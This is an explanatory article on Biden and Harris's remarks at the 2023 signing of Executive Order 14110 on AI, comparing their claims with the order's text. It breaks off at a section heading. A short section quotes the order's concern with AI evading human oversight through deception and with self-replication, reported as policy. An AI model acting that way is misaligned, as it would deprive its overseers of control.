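# Biden and Harris's Remarks at the Signing of Executive Order 14110 on Artificial Intelligence (30 October 2023)

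## How the order came about and what happened at the signing

On 30 October 2023, in the East Room of the White House, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The signing came eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images and sound on request) to a mass public. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke briefly before Biden, who discussed how AI could help and harm Americans and what he was telling the government to do about it. He called the order "the most significant action any government anywhere in the world has ever taken" on the safety of AI. The event lasted 23 minutes, according to the White House transcript.

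### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal primer for Congress, but nobody seriously disputes that presidents may issue them. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has under Article II of the Constitution or through delegation by Congress. So a president can tell the Department of Commerce to write guidelines, but needs a statute to put a new duty on a private company. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* quotes a House committee's 1957 observation that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly".

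For the parts of his order that applied to companies, Biden relied chiefly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and gather information from private industry for national defense. He did not mention his second legal basis in the speech. His message to Congress, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tied the order to a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. That emergency was the legal basis for planned rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained AI on their machines.

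A later president can also generally revoke an order with another signature, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. The Federal Register (2025) soon published Trump's instruction to review what agencies had done under the order. A statute would have lasted longer, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that Biden used an order because Congress could not agree on legislation.

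Most of the order assigns tasks to federal agencies. The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), Laurie Harris and Chris Jaikaran of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, with a new White House AI Council to coordinate them. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted 150 requirements in *By the Numbers* (2023). The two counts may be closer than they look, since Stanford's includes 42 tasks with no deadline and would come to 108 without them. Of the deadlines, 94 percent fell within a year. Stanford's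 researchers suspected that the haste was related to the electoral calendar, because a new president might revoke the order. The most common subject in their count, with 21 requirements, was hiring AI specialists into government, which Biden did not mention in his speech.

### The steps Harris and Biden cited

Both speakers presented the order as the latest in a series of actions. Harris started with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which she said came "before generative AI captured global attention". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, released it on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced it after a year of listening sessions, meetings and a formal request for information, in which hundreds of people took part. The *Blueprint* listed five protections. Automated systems should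 be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have some control over data about them, should know when an automated system is making or shaping a decision that affects them, and should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being instead.

Nelson and her co-authors had in mind cases far removed from chatbots: older people who lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm, a student wrongly accused of cheating by AI video surveillance, fathers arrested because of faulty facial recognition, and Black patients kept from a transplant by an AI's assumptions about kidney disease. None of the five protections in the science office's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was enforceable. Its disclaimer described the document as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy. In the East Room, Biden called it simply "the AI Bill of Rights",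 which made it sound more authoritative than it was.

Next came the voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and each of them promised eight things, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists. They would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
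- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system;
- let outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to show users that AI had produced a piece of content, such as watermarking, which embeds a hard-to-remove signal in the output;
- publish what their systems could and could not do;
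- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
- build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies made voluntary commitments on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

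Harris told the audience that the administration had gone to the companies to help ensure that they committed "to the principles in the blueprint". That description is generous, because the companies' commitments only partly match the Blueprint. Both documents include safety testing, and labeling AI content is related to the Blueprint's right to notice. But the Blueprint treats privacy and protection from discrimination as individual rights, while the commitments treat them mainly as research topics. The companies also promised nothing like a right to opt out and deal with a person. Much of the July list concerns security against theft and misuse, which the Blueprint's five headings hardly cover. In nine months, the administration's concerns had widened from software that ranks and screens people to include the most powerful new models, and the order covered both.

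The July announcement already mentioned a coming executive order. It also pointed to two diplomatic efforts that would produce results in the week of the signing. One was the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 group of industrial democracies was working out common rules for AI under Japan's chairmanship. Biden told the East Room audience that the G7 had "just set out the first-ever international code of conduct" for AI development. In a statement published that same day, the G7 leaders welcomed the code and a set of guiding principles, and committed to keeping both under review. Biden did not mention that the code was voluntary, though the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) says so in its opening line.

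Biden signed the order two days before the AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was hosting in the United Kingdom from 1 November. Harris was to fly there the day after the signing, and the order gave her a domestic measure to present. She said that she would work with allies to apply existing international rules to AI and, "where necessary", to build support for new ones. She also said that the administration meant its measures at home to serve as a model abroad.

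### What aides said had shaped Biden's view

On the morning of the signing, the Associated Press published *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an account of Biden's interest in AI that drew on his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Zients recalled the president's instruction: "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden wanted the government to move at least as fast as the technology. His urgency came from regret about social media, whose risks he thought Washington had addressed too late, to the detriment of young people's mental health.

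Biden had many briefings on AI before he signed the order. His science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet did so at two more. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about how AI might explain the origins of the universe. Another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods, since climate change had made the old records unreliable. In June 2023, at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, he met a group of civil society advocates and told them to take as long as they needed. Throughout this period, labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing.

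Reed, though, dwelt on what Biden had seen and heard for himself: fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry, and voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of a person's speech into an entire invented conversation. "He was as impressed and alarmed as anyone," Reed said. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's emphasis on labels and watermarks to these demonstrations, together with his worry that a scammer might call an older person in a relative's voice.

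One weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Reed. Its villain is a rogue AI, "the Entity", that sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. The viewing became the best-known detail of the story, and some retellings slightly exaggerated its importance. The Independent headlined its article *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*. Reed had joked that if Biden had not been worried already, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film can hardly have started Biden's concern, because he had already met the heads of four AI companies and a group of researchers by the time it reached cinemas in July 2023.

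The aides had an obvious interest in describing Biden as engaged on the day he wanted attention for his order, and nobody outside the White House could check most of what they said. Parts of their account match the speech, in which Biden mentioned the three-second voice recording and the exploration of the universe. Zients and Reed's account also fits Boak and O'Brien's report of the final review. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden went over the order with his staff in the Oval Office for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the Israel-Hamas war. According to Richards, presidents seldom take a direct part while agencies argue over the wording of an order. The budget office circulates drafts, Justice Department lawyers check them, and the president decides at the end whether to sign.

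### The ceremony

The audience included Cabinet members, members of Congress, state and local officials, and people from technology companies, business, labor, universities and civil rights groups. The only guest Biden named was the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Boak and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, a report updated that afternoon, that ReNika Moore, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union's racial justice program, also attended. Biden told the guests that many of them were "the originators of this technology".

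Harris's remarks ran to fewer than 500 words. She covered the Blueprint, the talks with companies and her trip to Britain, then praised the president. When she mentioned the many ways to define his leadership, Biden raised his eyebrows and the room laughed. As he took over, he told her, "I'm going to remind you of that," and then said he was teasing.

Biden began by explaining that he was a few minutes late because he had been on the phone with Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers. The union had just reached agreements with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis after a strike. Biden praised the terms, which included a pay rise of more than 30 percent, and noted that the members still had to vote on them. He then discussed collective bargaining in general and the latest growth figure, 4.9 percent for the quarter. He spoke roughly 600 words, more than Harris's entire speech, before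 he got to "today's announcement" on AI.

The AI part of the speech described the order under five headings, the first of which included the Defense Production Act. Toward the end, Biden returned to the limits of an executive order. He said twice, "We need Congress to act," and thanked Schumer for having "taken the reins on this issue like no one else could". Schumer was to bring a bipartisan group of senators to the White House the next day to discuss legislation. Biden specifically asked Congress for a law to stop technology companies from collecting children's personal data and targeting them with advertisements, which drew applause.

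Biden then walked to the signing table, read out the title of the order and signed it. As he left, reporters called out questions, none of them about AI. One asked how concerned he was about the rise in antisemitism, and he said he was "very concerned." Others asked about an antisemitic mob at a Russian airport that weekend and about the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Biden's reply to the airport question was inaudible.

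### The two official transcripts

The White House released one transcript, and the Government Publishing Office, the federal government's official publisher, released another, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). They differ only in small details for nearly all of the speech. The White House kept more of Biden's half-spoken words and more of the applause. The Publishing Office tidied these up and added subject headings, but misspelled Fain's name as "Fein" in the text. Both corrected the same slip near the end, where Biden reversed a favourite line about the power of America's example.

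The main difference between the White House and Government Publishing Office versions comes just after the signing. In the White House version, Biden thanks the audience, leaves the podium, and the questions begin. In the Publishing Office version, he returns to the podium before the questions to thank the businesses present and everyone involved in developing AI. He tells them "You've been incredibly responsible" and thanks them for "educating us on this as well". Only the Publishing Office version includes a final, unanswered question about whether Biden agreed with Netanyahu that it was not time for a truce.

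In both transcripts, Biden tells the guests before he signs that they are the reason for his optimism about America's future, but only the Publishing Office's version has him end by praising the companies for their responsibility. The White House transcript lacks those lines even though it continues past the signature into the reporters' questions, and neither version explains the gap. The praise changes the tone of the event, because some minutes earlier Biden had told the same companies that he would make them "prove" their most powerful systems safe.

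## How Harris and Biden described the risks of AI

Harris said that leaders in government, civil society and business had a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from harm by AI and to ensure that everyone could enjoy its benefits. She mentioned only harms that she called "predictable threats": algorithmic discrimination, data privacy violations and deepfakes. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software treats people unfairly because of their race, sex or another such trait. Deepfakes are audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show people saying or doing things they did not. Algorithmic discrimination and data privacy violations came directly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

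Harris wanted American rules to serve as a model abroad because, she said, a system built in one country could affect billions of people in others. She argued that the United States was home to the leading companies and could build agreement "in a way that no other country can".

Two days later, at the US Embassy in London, Harris repeated the sentence about duty almost word for word, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She began this speech with cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that could endanger millions, neither of which she had mentioned in the East Room. She said people often called these "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether other harms were not also existential for those who suffered them, such as an older man who loses his health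 coverage because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. She concluded that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum" of risk.

Harris used "existential" for both threats to humanity's survival and harms that can ruin one person's life, such as a wrongful denial of health coverage. Her point still holds, because harms that have already happened justify action without a forecast, and a definition of safety that covered only future catastrophes would exclude them. But her broader definition doesn't help a government with limited staff and money decide what to tackle first.

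Harris was also harder on the industry in London than in the East Room, where she had praised American companies for leading the world. At the embassy she said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies. She called the voluntary commitments "an initial step" and asked for legislation, while pointing out that existing consumer protection and privacy laws already applied to AI companies.

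### Safety and security

Biden began with beneficial uses of AI, including predicting the weather and finding commuters the shortest route home. The first harm he described was that AI made social media more addictive for teenagers by using their personal data to work out what would keep them "glued to their device". He cited Surgeon General Vivek Murthy's warning of a "profound risk of harm" to their mental health. The order contains no measure on social media or teenagers' data. To address the problem, Biden asked Congress later in the speech for a children's privacy law.

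Biden then went through the order under five headings. The first, safety and security, covered weapons, hacking, advanced chips and his demand that companies prove their most powerful systems are safe.

Biden promised that the Department of Energy would ensure that AI systems "don't pose chemical, biological, or nuclear risks". The text in the Federal Register is more modest. It gave the department 270 days to plan the development of tools for testing whether AI models could produce dangerous information of this kind, and then carry out the plan as far as its budget allowed. The department was also to develop safeguards to reduce the risk. This section of the order gave the department no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

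Biden did not mention the order's most practical measure against biological weapons. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA and other genetic material from commercial suppliers, and someone who had used AI to design a pathogen might need to buy it too. The order told the White House science office to write a framework for screening customers and the sequences they ordered. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government could influence private suppliers through this funding requirement without a new law.

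Biden said AI could also help hackers exploit flaws in "the software that makes our society run", and he promised "game-changing cyber protections" from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The order itself gave each department 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. A separate provision required agencies to assess how AI might make critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, easier to attack or more likely to fail.

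Biden's remark about keeping "cutting-edge AI chips" from undermining national security referred to export controls that the Commerce Department had tightened two weeks earlier. The order did not add to those controls.

### Trust, deepfakes and the three-second voice

Under his second heading, trust, Biden warned that people were already using deepfakes to smear reputations, spread fake news and commit fraud. While explaining that a fraudster needed only a three-second recording to imitate a person's voice, he broke off to say that he had watched a fake of himself and thought, "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed. He said the imitation was good enough to fool your family and even you, and that fraudsters could use it to persuade relatives to send money to someone they believed was in trouble.

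The joke gave The Independent's *Biden reacts to watching deepfakes of himself* its headline, and National Public Radio (NPR) opened its report with it.

Biden gave no source for the three-second figure, but it matches a prominent result published by Microsoft researchers in January 2023. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a system that copies a voice from a three-second sample. VALL-E treats speech much as a chatbot treats text. An audio compressor turns the sample into about 1,800 numerical codes. VALL-E takes these codes and the words it is to speak, and predicts the codes that would follow if the same person were speaking. One model produces a rough version that carries the speaker's identity, and another fills in finer detail. A decoder then turns the codes back into sound. VALL-E was trained on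 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, and it needed no further training to copy a new voice.

Wang and colleagues tested the system by cloning the voices of 40 speakers who were not in its training data. Listeners rated how closely each clip resembled the speaker's voice on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 4.38, compared with 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for the best earlier system. On a second set of speakers with more varied accents, it scored 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real speech. It also sometimes dropped or repeated words. The results support Biden's claim that a three-second recording is enough to clone a voice, but only six people rated the similarity of the voices. The experiment did not test whether a clone could fool a relative on the phone or, as Biden also claimed, the person whose voice was cloned. The researchers warned that people could use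 such a system to impersonate someone.

For *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), the security company McAfee found more than a dozen voice-cloning tools online, some of them free. One free tool produced what McAfee's researchers judged an 85 percent match from three to four seconds of speech. That figure is only a rough guide, because McAfee did the scoring itself and sells protection against online fraud. In its survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries, a tenth said that an AI voice scam had targeted them personally. Some of them may have been wrong about the AI, since a frightened person on the phone can also mistake a human impostor for a relative. McAfee also noted that a clone need not be perfect, because people who fear for a relative tend to accept the voice they expect to hear.

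Voice cloning soon improved. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a successor to VALL-E that reached human parity. A December 2025 article in Fortune described voice clones as indistinguishable from real speech and reported that some large retailers were receiving more than 1,000 AI scam calls a day.

### Why a watermark cannot vouch for a caller

To address these risks, Biden said the Commerce Department would help develop standards for watermarking and clearly labeling AI content. He said everyone had "a right to know" when AI had generated or altered what they were hearing or watching, and he promised that relatives who heard your voice on the phone would "know it's really you".

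A watermark cannot show that a voice is real. It can identify a recording as the output of a particular AI system, but its absence shows very little, because clones made with tools that don't add watermarks also lack one. Fraudsters can choose such a tool, and McAfee had found many available. Even if every large American company marked its output perfectly, a grandmother who received an unmarked call could not tell whether she was hearing her grandson or an impostor. She would also need a detector on her phone, and the watermark would have to survive the phone network's audio compression.

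The promise "it's really you" requires speakers to prove that their voices are genuine. McAfee recommended that family members agree on a code word in advance and ask for it whenever a caller wants help. Governments can similarly give people a way to verify official publications. Describing the labeling work six weeks after the signing, Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told a conference that citizens should be able to know that an official image or video was "the authentic material provided by their government", Fortune (2023) reported. That aim is achievable because the government can mark its own messages and, unlike a fraudster, wants people to verify them.

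Prabhakar's account was closer than Biden's to what the order required. Commerce had 240 days to report on existing methods of labeling, authenticating and detecting AI content, and another 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own material. This section of the order did not require private companies to label anything. If both offices had used all their time, agencies would have received their instructions in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

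Tools for automatically detecting unmarked fakes were of little help in 2023. When Keegan and other reporters at The Markup, a news site, annotated the White House's summary of the order, one of them called AI detectors "extremely unreliable". The order also encouraged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, to act against unwanted robocalls that AI made easier or worse. This was the provision closest to Biden's phone call, but he did not mention it.

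### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, less than twelve weeks after the signing, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI clone of Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. According to Fortune (2024), he denied that they had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden had easily won the primary as a write-in candidate.

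In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges of voter suppression, which carried up to seven years in prison, and of impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Regulators had already imposed financial penalties. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the next month, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A voluntary labeling standard would hardly have stopped Kramer, because his calls depended on voters believing the voice was Biden's. The penalty on Lingo is more promising, because it gives phone companies a reason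 to check what they transmit, whichever tool made the voice.

Mandatory labels also face a constitutional obstacle. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana, Susan Watters, ruled that the state could not enforce its new law on AI deepfakes in elections against a former state lawmaker and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). The ruling was based on the constitutional protection of free speech (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*) and covers only those who sued. But Biden's "right to know" would require someone to have a duty to disclose, and courts are especially wary of such duties in political speech, where a convincing fake may do the most public damage.

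### Privacy and civil rights

Biden's third topic was fundamental rights. He said AI could put people's privacy at greater risk and promised "leading-edge technology" to protect it. The order funded a research network on methods that let people use data without exposing the individuals in it. It also told the budget office to examine the personal information that federal agencies buy from data brokers, which Biden did not mention. The Markup's reporters thought this mattered because agencies had bought location data that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain.

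He then turned to discrimination, and specifically to software that helps decide who qualifies for housing, benefits or a job. He promised "clear guidance" for landlords, federal programs and federal contractors, and the order set a deadline for each:

- The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant screening could break fair housing and credit reporting law.
- The health and agriculture departments had 180 days to address automated decisions about benefits, including people's ability to appeal to a human reviewer.
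- The Labor Department had a year to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.

Guidance of this kind mostly explains how existing law applies, but it can still help a landlord who may not realize that a screening company's mistakes could create legal trouble. Keegan and colleagues noted that tenant-screening software was often inaccurate and that Latino applicants were at particular risk of false matches because they tend to have fewer distinct surnames. They also warned that enforcement might be difficult as the algorithms changed. In NPR's report, *President Biden signs executive order for AI oversight*, Shivaram likewise found little in the order to enforce protection against everyday harms such as discriminatory hiring.

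Biden also promised best practices for fairness in criminal justice, and said that federal offices would investigate and prosecute civil rights violations involving AI "when appropriate". The order gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction, among other uses. The report was to identify where AI could make policing more efficient and where it needed limits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped draft the administration's AI principles, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was one of the government's hardest problems. Biden's remarks included one sentence on criminal justice and did not mention the border.

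### Consumers, workers and American leadership

Under the fourth heading, consumers and workers, Biden promised cancer drugs that would work better and cost less, and a safety program to make sure that AI in health care would "do no harm". The order gave the health department a year to set up the program with organizations that already collect reports of medical errors. The program would record mistakes involving AI in a central database and use these records to develop recommendations. This is a sensible way to learn from accidents, but it depends on clinicians noticing that AI contributed to an error, and the recommendations would be informal.

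Biden warned that employers might use AI to "shortchange" workers and that it might disrupt their jobs. The order directed the Labor Department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for every hour worked, as the law already required. It also called for one report on AI's effects on the labor market and another on how well federal programs could support people who lost work to AI. Biden's promise to defend workers' rights to a fair wage and to organize went further than the order, which offered employers principles and best practices and directed agencies only to consider encouraging their use.

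The fifth heading, American leadership, was not about a particular harm. Biden said that foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would "show the way in AI", and he promised to attract the best talent. The order directed the State and Homeland Security departments to speed up visas for AI specialists and to look for easier routes to permanent residence. In line with Harris's idea of a model for the world, it also directed the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made, and to work with them on common principles for regulation. Congress had passed no AI statute, so the model the administration could show other governments consisted of voluntary commitments and an executive order.

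### What neither speaker mentioned

Harris and Biden described dangers from people who misuse AI and from institutions that rely on faulty systems. Biden introduced the hacking threat with the words "in the wrong hands", and the cyberattacks and biological weapons that Harris called existential in London would also involve people using AI. Neither mentioned the possibility of AI escaping human control. Biden came closest at the end of his speech, when he said that AI "tests the bounds of human understanding" and spoke of rights that "no creation can take away".

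The order did address the possibility that AI could evade human control. Its rules for companies centered on the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition in the Federal Register gives three examples of such a risk. Two are familiar from the speeches: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

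The order also addressed these risks in its rules on red-team testing, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to shut down.

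These are two short clauses in a 36-page text, and a president addressing the public had reason to prefer talking about dangers that people could recognize from their own lives. Some experts shared that preference. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a professor at Emory University, told Shivaram that the present danger was people using AI in ways that undermined equal opportunity, not AI "becoming too intelligent". Ajunwa thought the order, despite its long list of civil rights tasks, gave everyday harms too little attention.

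## The Defense Production Act: what Biden said and what the order required

According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023), Biden said early in the AI part of his speech that he was invoking the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the government used "in the most urgent of moments", such as mobilizing for war or developing COVID vaccines. The order would use "the same authority" to make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used". He said both "prove" and the closing phrase twice. He said this meant companies would have to tell the government about the large systems they were developing and share "rigorous independent test results" to prove that the systems posed no risk to national security or safety.

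The order created a duty to report, though a listener could reasonably have concluded that AI companies would now need a regulator's approval before selling a new system, as drug companies do before selling a new drug.

### Biden's sentence and section 4.2(a)

Section 4.2(a) gave the secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown that they intended to. According to the text in the Federal Register, the reports had to cover:

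- current and planned training of such models, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

Biden was therefore right that companies would have to tell the government about the large systems they were developing, but the rest of his claim went beyond what the order required. Because the reporting duty covered planned training, officials could learn of a model months before the public did.

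The section did not require the tests to be independent. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions dedicated teams that often work with a model's developers, and a company's own staff could fill that role. No clause ordered companies to run tests, either. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. After that, companies were to report results from tests based on the guidance, which seems to imply that they would run some. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 did mention independent experts, and Biden may have had those in mind.

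The order also set no standard of proof. Companies had to describe what they had done to "meet safety objectives", but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) noted that the order never specified these objectives. A company could have fully complied even if it reported that its model was good at helping people make biological weapons.

Biden used the phrase "before allowing them to be used", but section 4.2(a) did not mention release. It did not require companies to wait for a response from the government before releasing a model, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to block a release. The order's opening statement of policy is closer to Biden's phrase. It calls for ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". Another section gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend how the government might regulate the training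 and release of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, including through required safety evaluations. The administration probably would not have asked for these recommendations if it had thought that section 4.2(a) already imposed such rules.

### Which models counted

Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The requirement also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data center, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Morrison Foerster calculated that reaching that speed would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

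At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would take 29 days.

| Training run | Operations | Time at 10^20 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 17 minutes |
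| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 52 minutes |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 days |
| General threshold | 10^26 | 11.6 days |

The research organization Epoch, cited by Henshall (2023) in TIME, estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public, with a fifth of the threshold amount. No developer had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so nobody had finished building the "most powerful systems" in Biden's sentence. This was deliberate, according to someone who attended a White House briefing where an official said that current models would fall below the threshold and the next generation would probably exceed it. Epoch found that the computation used in training was doubling every six months, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months.

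Computation is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called it a "crude proxy" for a model's abilities in comments to Henshall. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned that companies might aim for the same performance with slightly less computation, especially if they feared for their trade secrets. Morrison Foerster expected this too, because Nvidia had already designed chips to fall just below the limit in American export controls.

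### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles, or parts, were still in force when Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues reviewed it for the Institute for Law & AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). Title I lets the president make companies fill certain contracts ahead of others, and purports to give the president a broad power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government pay for production through subsidies, purchases and loans. Title VII contains various other powers, including section 705, which lets the president gather information.

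The order cites the Act without naming a section. Bullock and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on section 705, partly because the order's request for "information, reports, or records" uses that section's terms. Raimondo had also described the measure in January 2024 as a survey under the Act.

Under Section 705, the president may require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. A court can order anyone who defies a subpoena to comply. Willfully withholding required information can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The section provides no penalty for a company that honestly reports a dangerous model.

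Biden's phrase "the same authority" is true of the Act as a whole, but the vaccine effort depended on other parts of it. Under Title I, the government gave priority to orders for the equipment and chemicals that vaccine developers needed. Under Title III, the Defense Department awarded $138 million in May 2020 to strengthen the vaccine supply chain. The wartime comparison has the same weakness. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used the Act to prioritize defense contracts and expand industry during the Korean War (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). The Act was not in force during the Gulf War because Congress had let it lapse, and President George H. W. Bush imitated some of its provisions by executive order.

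In all these cases the government wanted more of something quickly. It has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. The Commerce Department completed a survey of communications technology in 2022, and had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994. These surveys were the real precedent for Biden's reporting requirement.

### What officials said and what others understood

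On the day of the signing, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave a more exact account than Biden's. He told Popular Science, for its article *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, that the government would set standards and that companies would have to notify it of large-scale development and share their test results. But he added that a system "needs to be safe, secure, and trustworthy" before it reaches the public. In January 2024 he said that companies "need to meet that bar", according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The same article reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests.

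Raimondo told CNBC the day after the signing that the reports would allow her department "to judge whether that's enough", and that the department planned to hold companies accountable. She did not explain what it would do if a company's precautions were not enough.

Some accounts of the order were mistaken, which is understandable given what the president had said. In *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, Zahn (2023) of ABC News reported that companies had to conduct safety tests and that the government could force them to improve or abandon a product if the results were worrying. Popular Science wrote that AI programs would have to meet NIST's standards before release. Even a White House spokesperson, as Morrison Foerster noted, told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would apply to all future commercial models in the country, although the compute threshold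 exempted most of them.

Henshall asked several experts what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, called this "totally unclear". She still thought it made sense for the government to require the reports, because a few companies were telling it that they did not know what their systems could do and thought they might be dangerous.

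Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to step in. He thought it might block the model's release or even order the company to delete it, since the Act could force companies to stop producing things as well as to produce them. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force and the Army, disagreed. He considered the reporting requirement already "very aggressive" and thought using the Act against the developer of an unsafe model would be "a stretch".

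Toner and Blanchard were closer to the order's text than Hammond, who was describing powers in the Act that the order did not use. Bullock and colleagues imagine a president using Title I to steer scarce chips toward approved developers, or to make other developers prioritize different work. They call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president has used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. An alarming report could have led Biden to try something similar, but he would have needed to make a new decision and probably defend it in court.

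### The legal dispute

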